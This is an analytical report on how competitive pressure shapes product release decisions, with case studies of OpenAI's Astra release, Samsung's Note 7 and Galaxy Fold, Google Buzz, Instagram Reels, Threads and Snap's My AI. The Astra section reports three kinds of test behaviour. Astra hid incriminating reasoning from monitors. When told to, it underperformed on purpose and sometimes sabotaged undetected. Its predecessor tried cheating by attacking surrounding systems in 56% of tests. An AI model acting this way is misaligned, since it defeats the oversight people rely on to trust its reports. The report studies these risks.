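OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.6 at first, but the stated reason was a government request rather than a rival or an unfinished safeguard. Officials asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners while they worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned the general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began.

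For a few days in late June, the government therefore held back both companies' newest models. Because restricting only one company sends customers to its rival, restricting both removes some of the pressure to hurry.

### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

On 6 August, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra, the company's next major model, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company expanded its tests and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

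This delay was OpenAI's own decision. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay lasted.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were already sufficient for release, and it began the release two days later. It published the full safety results only at launch, so outsiders could not examine them beforehand.

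OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organizations got it on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first, with more defenders to follow. This restriction also stops some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

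The first stage lasted only a week. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A week is long enough to catch an obvious fault, but too short for defenders to find and repair many flaws. The lasting protection came from withholding Astra's strongest hacking functions from ordinary users, much as Anthropic had done with Fable.

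### Were Astra's safeguards ready?

OpenAI published more evidence to support Astra's release than it had for many earlier releases. In tests where someone tries to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. OpenAI therefore added other defenses, including classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk.

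Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody was trying to misuse it. OpenAI gave both models very hard security tasks and left them able to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted against releasing it. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

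This weakens both the monitoring and the tests, since a model that can hide its reasoning might also hide bad intentions from its examiners. OpenAI replied that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. The company said it took the trend seriously but did not claim to have solved the problem. It released Astra with extra monitoring, which required significant computing power.

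Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release Astra quickly. Fable had been back on sale for two months, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as "striving to regain the initiative". Companies prepare such launches well in advance, so the timing is not evidence that one company set another's date.

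OpenAI cited its safeguards as the reason Astra was safe to release. It did not cite the clause in its framework that takes competitors into account, or argue that release was safe because rivals had already caught up. That argument would be hard to sustain, since OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The test results support OpenAI's explanation of why it could release Astra, but they cannot rule out that competition made its managers quicker to call the safeguards sufficient. No internal record of that decision is public.

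### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI also paused some work on future models twice, both times after its models gained access to outside systems without permission. On 18 August it disclosed that it had already stopped, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on the newest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

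The first pause had a basis in OpenAI's rules, which committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had worked out further protections (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, four days before OpenAI disclosed this pause, Anthropic said it would not need one for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies could have been right, since their models and security problems differed, but they also had different rules. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran its control. In its revised policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

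OpenAI stopped some training while its main rival publicly declined to, and it still launched Astra on 3 September. However, the pauses were short, and OpenAI has not shown what effect they had on the schedule of later models. They also affected development more than sales, and Astra stayed on the market during the second. An unpopular six-month pause would have been a harder test of whether a company can sustain a pause alone.

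Other costs will last longer. The monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August uses extra computing power, which the company said it would not charge customers for, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint slowdown with rival laboratories, which suggests he did not want OpenAI to bear such costs alone. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long these efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

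After the second pause, OpenAI extended staged access to its own employees. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. Employees who work with a model every day may notice problems that a short test would miss, but they also see how useful it is and may be among the first to want it released.

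## Smartphones: the Galaxy Note 7 and the first folding phones

Mistakes are harder to undo for a phone maker than for an AI company, which can restrict a model or switch it off remotely, because a phone maker has to get faulty phones back from their owners. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 twice in six weeks because the phones were catching fire, and reporters blamed a rush to beat Apple's next iPhone. Three years later, the head of Samsung's phone business admitted that he had launched a folding phone too soon.

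### The plan to beat the iPhone

Samsung had the market for large, expensive phones almost to itself until Apple released the iPhone 6 Plus in 2014. Samsung responded by moving the 2015 launch of its Galaxy Note from September to August, a few weeks before Apple's next announcement. Apple still took some of the market, and in December 2015 Samsung appointed a new mobile chief, Koh Dong-jin (D.J. Koh).

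Early in 2016, Samsung's managers heard that the next iPhone would look like the previous two and have no striking new features. Koh and other leaders saw an opportunity and decided to launch the Note 7 earlier, according to Lee and Lee's *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources familiar with the decision. They approved a launch date ten days earlier than the previous year's and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. One supplier said that Samsung's staff kept changing the specifications and that some had begun sleeping at the office.

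Reuters reported something similar in an article that Fortune ran as *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (Toh, 2016). A Samsung executive told Reuters that even the company's experienced engineers were under growing strain because "everything is on a very tight schedule". He said this before the recall, so he was not looking for someone to blame for it.

Samsung replied that it releases products only after "proper completion of the development process". Koh later denied rushing to beat the iPhone, according to an Associated Press report (CFJC Today, *Samsung*, 2017). Carriers also had their usual testing time, starting in May, IndustryWeek reported. That is evidence against an extreme rush, but carriers mainly check that a device works on their networks. An executive at one carrier told Bloomberg that his team had concentrated on antennas and data speeds.

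Samsung was reacting to a launch that had not happened yet. An expected launch works like a deadline, because delay does a firm modest harm until the rival's product goes on sale, and much more after that. The firm therefore has a strong reason to finish by that date, even if its testers want more time.

### Two recalls in six weeks

Samsung began selling the Note 7 on 19 August 2016, and within days owners were posting pictures of charred phones. Samsung had counted 35 cases worldwide by 1 September. Managers were debating whether to recall every phone or only replace the batteries. An engineer wrote on an internal message board that Samsung should recall them all and that he was willing to give up his bonus. On 2 September, Koh announced that the company would replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped.

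Samsung made the announcement before working out with regulators how the exchange would operate. It told customers to switch their phones off, then a few days later offered a software update to prevent overheating, which suggested they could keep using the phones. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall on 15 September. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* lists 92 reports of overheating that Samsung had received in the US by then, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage.

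Scans had shown an anomaly in batteries from Samsung SDI, an affiliate, but not in those from the other supplier, Amperex Technology (ATL), according to Electronic Design's *Failure to engage regulators early may have doomed smartphone* (2016). Samsung therefore put ATL batteries in the replacement phones. On 22 September the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards approved the recall plan and said the new batteries were safe, as Toh (2016) reported in *South Korea Demands More Safety Tests for Samsung’s Note 7*. The agency also ordered X-ray tests of batteries before shipment.

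The replacements then caught fire too. One did so aboard a Southwest Airlines plane on 5 October, according to Consumer Reports. AT&T and T-Mobile stopped handing out replacements on 9 October (Fortune, 2016), a day before Samsung told shops to stop selling the phone. Samsung ended production on 11 October.

| | Original phones | Replacement phones |
|---|---|---|
| Phones in customers' hands | 1.59 million | 1.47 million |
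| Reports of overheating | 220 | 119 |
| Cases linked to the phone or battery | 85 | 55 |
| Linked cases per million phones | 53 | 37 |

The counts come from the Associated Press' *Samsung Galaxy Note 7 troubles, by the numbers* (2016). The replacements look somewhat safer, but most owners had used them for three weeks or less, so the rate per week of use may have been just as high.

Early injury figures were unreliable. When the American recall grew to 1.9 million phones in October, CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* listed 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new, and 13 reports of burns, half the September number. At least 19 of the first 92 overheating reports must have been removed, presumably because Samsung or the regulator could not confirm them.

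Samsung estimated that the Galaxy Note 7 recall cost at least $5.3 billion. By January 2017 it had recovered about 96% of the phones, which left roughly 120,000 with their owners.

### Two different battery faults

A lithium-ion battery contains two long strips of metal foil, the positive and negative electrodes, wound together with a thin insulating separator between them. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and may heat up until it burns.

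To find out why the phones were catching fire, Samsung assigned 700 engineers to test more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. The engineers built a plant that charged and discharged them automatically, and they reproduced the fires. Samsung also hired the American firms UL and Exponent to examine the batteries and electronics, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland to examine assembly and logistics. Samsung and the three firms announced their findings together on 23 January 2017.

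In the Samsung SDI batteries, the pouch that held the electrodes was too small and bent the negative electrode in one corner, which could damage the separator and let the electrodes touch. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, Exponent, 2017) reported this damage in every such battery the investigators examined. *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* (Humrick, 2017) reported that UL also found the separator was too thin in some samples.

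ATL's pouches were big enough, but poor welding had left sharp bumps of metal on a tab attached to the positive electrode. As the battery swelled and shrank in normal use, the bumps could push through to the negative electrode. Some batteries also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the tab. The investigators found nothing in the phone's electronics that would have started the fires.

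Some outsiders doubted that this explanation was complete. The Los Angeles Times' *Samsung blames battery defects for Galaxy Note 7 fires* quotes Park Chul Wan, a former director at a state-owned Korean research institute, who said Samsung had explained why the batteries were vulnerable but not what set off the fires. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, thought it extremely unlikely that two suppliers would both have problems with the same phone.

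Moorhead's objection is strong if the two faults were independent, but the first recall had created a sudden need for ATL's batteries. A Korean government laboratory found the same faults in a separate investigation, as Yoon (2017) reported in *Gov't confirms Note 7 probe findings*. It tested a much smaller sample of 60 phones and 169 batteries, plus a few badly swollen units from Samsung. The agency in charge said better quality control by Samsung and its suppliers could have prevented the accidents.

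### Did the hurry cause the fires?

The engineers found faults in the battery pouches and welds, and the press reported on deadlines, but no published document connects the first fault, the undersized pouch, to the schedule. A hurried designer may be more likely to make a pouch too small, especially if the customer keeps changing the specifications. But Samsung was also asking for a battery with 17% more capacity than the last Note's, and an unhurried designer could have made the same mistake. Samsung accepted responsibility for setting the battery targets and for failing to find the problems before release.

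More time might not have helped Samsung find the first fault unless it had also used different tests. About one original phone in 19,000 had a confirmed failure during its few weeks on the market. At that rate, testing 1,000 phones for the same period would give about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure, and a 95% chance would require about 56,000 phones. Ten more days of ordinary use would therefore probably have revealed nothing. But the bent electrode was visible in every Samsung SDI battery that investigators examined, so somebody who opened a handful and knew what to look for could have found it in a day.

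The second fault did result from haste, according to Samsung. Justin Denison, a Samsung executive in the United States, said the supplier had introduced the defect in the rush to make enough batteries for the replacements (reproduced in APH Networks' *Samsung answers burning Note 7 questions, vows better batteries*). Digital Trends reported that the trouble began when Samsung raised its order to about 10 million batteries. White confirms part of this, saying that the first ATL batteries Exponent examined did not have the defect but batteries made later did. Samsung was right about the ATL batteries it checked in September but wrongly assumed that the next few million would be the same.

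Samsung rushed the second time in response to the recall, though competition probably added to the pressure. The company wanted to limit the damage to its reputation and resume Note 7 sales, and the new iPhone had gone on sale in mid-September.

The evidence that Samsung reset its release threshold is weaker than it is for Google's Bard. Nobody has reported that a reviewer asked Samsung to hold the Note 7 back, or that its leaders knew about the battery faults and shipped anyway. They may have accepted a higher chance of an unknown fault without ever discussing it. That would have made financial sense only if the increase was very small. If launching ten days earlier was worth $100 million, for example, and a recall cost $5.3 billion, the early launch would pay only if it raised the chance of a recall by less than about two percentage points.

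### The laboratory Samsung owned

American phone companies require batteries to be certified under a program run by their trade association, CTIA, which had approved 28 laboratories to do the tests. Samsung used one of its own, and CTIA told The Wall Street Journal that no other manufacturer certified its batteries in-house. Apple reportedly used outside laboratories, and Motorola tested its batteries itself before sending them elsewhere for certification (Journal report summarized in Toh, 2016, *Samsung Reportedly Self-Tested Its Galaxy Note 7 Batteries*).

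Samsung tested the Galaxy Note 7's batteries in its own laboratory and found no problem in either the original or the replacement phones, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*. A manufacturer's laboratory has an obvious conflict of interest when a launch date is near, but Samsung did not adopt this arrangement to beat the 2016 iPhone. It had tested phones there since 2009, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung self-tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries* (2016). CTIA said it had certified more than 1,500 batteries without previously seeing a problem of this kind.

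An outside laboratory might also have missed the faults. The Korean agency was independent of Samsung, and it declared the replacement batteries safe less than three weeks before Samsung abandoned the phone. The agency had ordered X-rays of the batteries. GSMArena's *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation* explains that X-rays would have revealed the first fault, the bent electrodes, but that finding the second, the bad welds, meant taking batteries apart. Korea had also required safety tests only before mass production, so the tests could miss defects introduced later. After the fires, the agency planned to retest batteries with new designs every two years.

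### What Samsung changed

Samsung introduced an eight-point battery check. Staff now overcharge batteries, puncture them with nails and expose them to extreme temperatures. They also inspect batteries by eye and by X-ray, charge and discharge large numbers of them, test for leaks, take some apart, simulate heavy use, and look for changes in voltage during manufacturing. Samsung's *8-Point Battery Safety Check* says the staff who take batteries apart examine the tab welding and the insulating tape, both of which went wrong at ATL.

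Reports differ on how much of this was new. GSMArena reported that Samsung had not previously used X-rays or taken batteries apart, while Android Authority's *Here's Samsung's new 8-step battery safety test* describes both as improved versions of existing tests. If GSMArena is right, Samsung lacked the two tests best suited to finding the faults, so delaying the launch might not have been enough to reveal them.

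Samsung also set up a Battery Advisory Group of four outside experts, including professors from Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford (Samsung, 2017). The company said they would give objective advice and did not mention any power to block a launch. Samsung postponed its next major phone, the Galaxy S8, which it would normally have announced in February, according to Nanaimo News Now's *Samsung details causes of Note 7 fires but questions remain*. It had to explain the fires before it could expect people to buy another phone.

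### The Galaxy Fold

Samsung planned to start selling its first folding phone, the Galaxy Fold, in April 2019 for about $2,000. Two Chinese competitors, Huawei and Xiaomi, were preparing their own folding phones. Samsung gave the Fold to reviewers before the sale date, and the screens on several of the reviewers' phones flickered or went dark within two days.

Samsung had claimed that the screen could survive 200,000 folds, or about 110 a day for five years, as Silicon UK's *Samsung Boss Admits Rushing Galaxy Fold Launch* reported. The fold test seems to have covered only some of the ways a phone can be damaged in everyday use. In a statement in Fortune (2019), Samsung said that impacts on exposed parts of the hinge could have damaged some screens, and that something had got inside one phone. Samsung postponed the Fold on 22 April, days before it was due to reach customers.

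"It was embarrassing. I pushed it through before it was ready," Koh told The Independent and other news organizations that summer. Digital Trends reported that he attributed the hurry to competition from Huawei and Xiaomi. An executive has little to gain by inventing a confession like this, so it is good evidence that competition changed what Samsung was willing to release. A document from before the launch would be stronger evidence, because Koh did not say what he had known about the screen at the time. No comparable admission exists for the Note 7, which was also dangerous in a different way, since it could burn people, while a broken folding screen only wasted the $2,000 spent on the phone.

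Giving phones to reviewers served here as a small form of staged access, although Samsung was presumably hoping for publicity. According to Android Police (2019), Koh said that reviewers had found problems Samsung had not thought of, and that the company was now testing more than 2,000 devices. The same precaution would have done little for the Note 7, because a few dozen reviewers can find a fault that breaks many phones within two days but would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one phone in 19,000.

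### Huawei waits

Samsung's postponement gave Huawei a chance to sell its folding phone, the $2,600 Mate X, first. Huawei's online store had listed it for June, but on 14 June 2019 the company said it would wait until September. A spokesperson told CNBC that Huawei was being more "cautious" after Samsung's trouble and added, "We don't want to launch a product to destroy our reputation." MacRumors' *Huawei Delays Launch of Foldable Smartphone* (2019) quotes both remarks.

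The remark about reputation suggests that Samsung's trouble led Huawei to expect a greater loss from a failure of its own, which would make this a reset toward caution. But the broken screens were also new evidence about folding phones in general, which gave Huawei a reason to test for longer even if its standard had not changed. Vincent Pang, a Huawei executive, told The Wall Street Journal that the company wanted to improve the screen and test it further, according to NDTV. Both motives probably played a part, but Huawei's statements do not show how much each one mattered.

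Huawei had other reasons to wait. The US government had put it on a trade blacklist in May, and Meyer's *Huawei Delays Its Foldable Mate X Phone* (2019) reported that certification also contributed to the delay. The Next Web's *Huawei delays the foldable Mate X to avoid Samsung’s mistakes* (2019) notes that Huawei had never officially announced a release date, which made the postponement less awkward. With the Fold off the market, Huawei also lost fewer sales by waiting than it would have a few months earlier. AppleInsider reported that Huawei postponed the Mate X again in August to carry out extra tests.

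## Social network features: Google Buzz, Instagram Reels and Threads

A phone maker has to build and ship every unit, but a social network can copy a rival's feature and give it to millions of existing users within days. A company can copy quickly without accepting more harm if it puts more engineers on the project and keeps its usual checks. A skipped check or a limit the company stopped enforcing is therefore better evidence of a lower release threshold than speed is.

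| | Google Buzz, 2010 | Instagram Reels, 2020 | Threads, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Facebook and Twitter | TikTok | Twitter |
| Usual check | Trial by employees' friends and families | Not public | Not public |
| What the company did | Tested on its own staff only | Launched with too few safeguards, a former researcher says | Launched without the European Union |
| Harm | Exposed people's email contacts | More bullying and hate in comments than on the main Instagram feed | Broad data collection, but no documented injury |
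| Outcome | Settlement with 20 years of privacy assessments | Meta denies wrongdoing | EU launch five months later |

### Google Buzz and its 20,000 testers

Google launched Buzz inside Gmail, its email service, on 9 February 2010 to compete with services such as Facebook and Twitter, according to TechRadar. A new social network is not much use to someone who has no friends on it, so Google made new users automatically follow people they often emailed or chatted with. It also showed those connections on users' public profiles.

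Google had a program called Trusted Tester, which gave products to employees' friends and relatives before launch. Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* that Google did not use the program for Buzz and tested the service only on its own staff of more than 20,000. According to Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010), which cites the BBC, the team bypassed the standard trial to launch quickly.

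Within a day, users found that Buzz was exposing their contacts, who included former spouses, patients, students and employers. Thousands complained. One commentator warned that the Iranian or Chinese government could use Buzz to look for political activists' unknown connections.

Unlike the Galaxy Note 7's rare battery failures, Buzz's fault was easy to see. Even if only one outsider in 100 objected to the public contact lists, a group of 300 outside testers would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Google's 20,000 employees were a much larger group, but they may have overlooked the same problem. A post on the mailing list NNSquad suggested that people who shared information freely at work might not notice how carefully others keep their contacts separate.

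Google made the lists easier to hide two days after the launch. It then replaced automatic following with suggestions that users could decline, according to ITPro's *Google forced into second Buzz backtrack*. Bradley Horowitz, the executive in charge, argued that a company should develop a social product in public and "rapidly iterate" instead of finishing it in secret. That approach works well for fixing a badly placed button, but an update cannot undo the exposure of a woman's email contacts to her abusive ex-husband.

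Todd Jackson, the product manager, apologized and said that testing on staff was not the same as "letting Gmail users play with Buzz in the wild". GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reported that Google was considering changing how it tested new Buzz features.

The skipped trial suggests that Google accepted more risk than usual with Buzz, but it is weaker evidence of a reset in the company's risk tolerance than the plans Google made after ChatGPT. Facebook and Twitter had been around for years, so Google was catching up with established services rather than responding to a particular launch. Its managers also seem to have been unaware of the problem, and Horowitz said they had not anticipated the anger. Competition may have done as much harm by influencing Buzz's design as by influencing its schedule, because the automatic lists that exposed people were also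 Google's quickest way to fill an empty network.

### Twenty years of privacy assessments

In March 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Google. The FTC complained that Google had used Gmail contacts to build Buzz without asking users, although it had promised in its privacy policy to get consent before using people's information for a new purpose. The complaint did not address the skipped product trial.

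The FTC said the choices Google offered were also misleading. Gmail users saw two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". People who chose "Nah" could still have followers on Buzz, and could appear on those followers' public profiles if they already had a Google profile. If they later clicked a Buzz link in Gmail, Google enrolled them without telling them, according to an FTC blog post. A "Turn off Buzz" option did not fully remove them.

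Google settled without admitting that it had broken the law. FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the main terms, which apply to all of Google's products:

- Google may not misrepresent how it protects personal information.
- It must get users' express consent before a product change shares their information with third parties in ways that contradict its earlier statements.
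- It must run a privacy program that covers the risks of new and existing products.
- An independent professional must assess that program every two years for 20 years.

One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, supported putting the settlement out for public comment but had substantial reservations about the consent rule. He wondered why Google had agreed to a rule that seemed so contrary to its interests, and raised the possibility that it hoped the government would use the rule as leverage against its competitors. The rule would put Google at less of a disadvantage if it slowed those competitors down too.

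The FTC's order became final in October 2011. In August 2012, the agency announced that Google had agreed to pay $22.5 million over charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about advertising cookies. It was the largest penalty the FTC had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders. Google had already closed Buzz by then. The order allowed the FTC to penalize Google for violations, but not to block its launches.

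The assessments were less demanding than they sounded. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that they covered just seven vague points, such as whether Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The assessors relied on assertions by Google's management. Gray quotes a security specialist who said of a similar certificate that a company "gets to design their own high-jump bar" and an outsider confirms that the company cleared it.

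An assessment covering 2016 to 2018, which EPIC (2022) published, found Google's privacy controls effective. Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems a company overlooked or failed to explain, which an audit based on management's assertions will rarely find. Buzz was a problem of this kind, so 20 years of such assessments might not prevent another. Having a few hundred outsiders test each product before launch would probably do more.

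### Reels and borderline content

In 2020, when TikTok was growing very quickly, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) added a feed of short videos called Reels to Instagram. The Information reported that Meta, in a court filing against the FTC's antitrust suit, highlighted how it had changed its operations to respond to TikTok, in part by launching Reels. Meta had an interest in stressing this competition because it was fighting a claim that it held a monopoly.

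Most of the evidence about Reels' safeguards comes from a BBC investigation by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford in March 2026, which MyJoyOnline republished in full. Matt Motyl, a researcher at Meta from 2019 to 2023, told them that the company had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards and had moved as fast as possible regardless of the effect on users. In an internal study he shared with them, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent.

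These figures are relative, and the BBC did not report the underlying rates. Seven bullying comments on Reels for every four on the main feed could mean seven and four per 1,000 comments, or per 100,000. The study also compares two parts of Instagram after the launch, so it does not show whether Meta's standards changed as TikTok grew. Videos that reach more strangers may attract more abuse even with identical safeguards. A comparison with another Instagram feature that was equally new but launched without a strong rival would be better evidence of whether Meta had lowered its threshold for release.

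Former employees said Meta put 700 people into expanding Reels while refusing its safety teams two child protection specialists and ten more people to work on elections. Those 12 posts would have added less than 2% to the Reels hiring, so money alone is unlikely to explain the refusal. However, the BBC did not say how many safety staff Meta already had, and Meta says it has invested heavily in safety.

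Motyl also described a "power imbalance" in how Meta approved changes. By this account, safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to introduce a protective feature, and the Reels team had reason to refuse because toxic posts held people's attention better. At most firms, the worry is instead that reviewers cannot stop a product. A launch delay costs a company sales only until the launch, whereas a safeguard that makes people spend less time on an app costs advertising revenue for as long as it is in place.

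The best evidence of a reset concerns a decision made after the launch. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, had worked on a team that reduced the amount of "borderline" content in people's feeds. Social media companies use this term for posts that are harmful but legal, such as misogynistic posts and conspiracy theories. Tim said senior management, worried about losing ground to TikTok, then told the team to allow more borderline content and gave the company's fallen share price as a reason. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who he believed reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

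If Tim's account is accurate, Meta knowingly relaxed an existing limit in response to a rival, with no new evidence that the posts were less harmful. That fits the definition of a reset more closely than anything known about Buzz. But Tim is one anonymous source, and the BBC gave no date for the decision and published no document recording it. A company might also relax such limits because it thinks it has been suppressing too much legal speech.

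TikTok may have loosened its own standards as well. Ruofan Ding, who helped build its recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, said he noticed more borderline posts as the company revised its algorithm almost weekly to gain market share. TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated". Meta also denied the claims, saying, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." It pointed to its strict policies and new protections for teenagers' accounts. The statements the BBC printed did not address the comment study or the staffing figures.

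Court cases have made more internal documents public, though these concern Instagram and Facebook in general more than Reels. Fortune (2024) reported that messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 in a New Mexico lawsuit show Meta knew adult strangers could contact children on Instagram. In March 2026, a jury in that case found that Meta had willfully broken the state's consumer protection laws and awarded $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to News From The States. After a second phase of the trial, the New Mexico Department of Justice valued the judgment at $942 million, including an abatement fund, with five years of supervised reform. MLex (2026) reported that in August other states used internal documents at trial to argue that Meta had misled users about safety.

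Such penalties increase the expected cost of harming users, but they come late. Instagram had revenue of about $32 billion in 2021, so the New Mexico judgment equals about 11 days of revenue at that rate. The state won it more than five years after Reels appeared. Managers worried about the next quarter's revenue could easily have given such a loss little weight, though further judgments would make such losses harder to ignore.

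### Threads in Britain and the European Union

Meta launched Threads, a text-based app linked to Instagram accounts, on 5 July 2023, while its rival Twitter was struggling. More than 30 million people joined on the first day, according to Akin Gump's *‘Thread’-ing the Needle*. The app was available in more than 100 countries, including the United States and Britain, but Meta did not release it in the European Union until 14 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *X rival Threads launches in EU after overcoming regulatory challenges* (2023).

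The main obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest technology companies. Meyer (2023) explained in *Threads already has over 30 million users* that the law bars these companies from combining people's data across their main services without explicit consent. Threads could import data from Instagram, including users' behavior and the advertising they saw. Meta knew about the EU's rule before it launched Threads, whereas Google agreed to a somewhat similar consent rule only after Buzz had caused harm.

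No regulator had blocked Threads in the EU. An Irish data protection official said only that Meta had reported "no plans" for an EU launch at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Threads App Launch Postponed in EU Amid Data Privacy Concerns*. Meta told Computer Weekly that it was delaying Threads because of "upcoming regulatory uncertainty". The law would not take full effect until 2024, so Meta could perhaps have launched in July and changed the app later. But Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told The Verge that the company did not want to release anything that wasn't "forward-compatible" with the rules it expected, according to an article reposted on Hubzilla.

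The law allowed fines of up to 10% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. For Meta, that would have been about $12 billion based on its 2021 revenue, more than 500 times what Google paid over Safari. The risk of such a large fine gave Meta a strong reason to wait, even though it faced the same rival.

Differences between companies cannot explain why Threads had different release dates in Britain and the EU, because the company, product and rival were the same in both places. Britain kept the EU's general data protection law when it left the union, but the Digital Markets Act did not apply there, which suggests that the Act was the reason for the EU delay. It may not have been the only reason, since Matthey Claudet also discusses an EU court ruling from the same period on how competition authorities may treat breaches of data protection law. Waiting was also easier for Meta because Threads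 was already attracting users elsewhere.

On the public evidence, Threads was an ordinary fast copy that Meta released first where the law allowed it. Unlike with Buzz and Bard, there are no reports that the company skipped a usual test or overruled its reviewers. The delay elsewhere does not show that the July version was dangerous, or that Meta had lowered its safety threshold for Americans and Britons.

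Meta planned to let Europeans read Threads without creating a profile, according to iphonewalle's *Threads Is Coming to the EU in December* (2023), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Europeans therefore got more choice about their data, but they waited five months for a new alternative to Twitter under a law meant partly to help new competitors enter the market. Nobody has measured whether the extra choice was worth the delay.

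## Chatbots for teenagers at Snapchat and Meta

ChatGPT's success pushed Google into releasing Bard, and social networks soon added chatbots to apps that accept users from the age of 13. Snap introduced My AI in Snapchat in February 2023, and Meta released AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities, in early 2024. Snap later wrote that teenagers might tell My AI too much about themselves or rely on it for emotional support, which could leave them isolated.

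### My AI's seven weeks with subscribers

Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February and gave it to all British users on 19 April. These dates come from *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

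Snap staged access to My AI by starting with subscribers, but this did little to protect children. During the seven weeks when only subscribers had access, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in Britain were 13 to 17 years old. In April, when Snap released it to everyone, teenagers were about 13% of its monthly users. Daily and monthly figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Snap sometimes used the subscription to see how its keenest users received new features, and many of those users were teenagers.

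Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March, and they met on 20 April, the day after the full release. When the regulator asked for Snap's risk assessment, the company called it a "live document" that it did not want to share yet. It handed over complete copies in June, after the ICO formally demanded them.

It is unclear how much competition hurried Snap. The company told the ICO that it had waited for ChatGPT because it wanted technology good enough to serve its users, a reason to launch that does not depend on rivals. Snap went from first idea to launch in less than two months, which is fast. But nobody has reported that its staff asked for a delay, and it had no earlier chatbot to compare with My AI, so the evidence that competition changed what Snap would release is weak.

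### What Snap's risk assessment left out

British law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Snap's first assessment of My AI is dated 24 February 2023, three days before the launch, and Snap had written three more versions by the end of May. On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary notice that found fault with all four. Snap sent a fifth in November.

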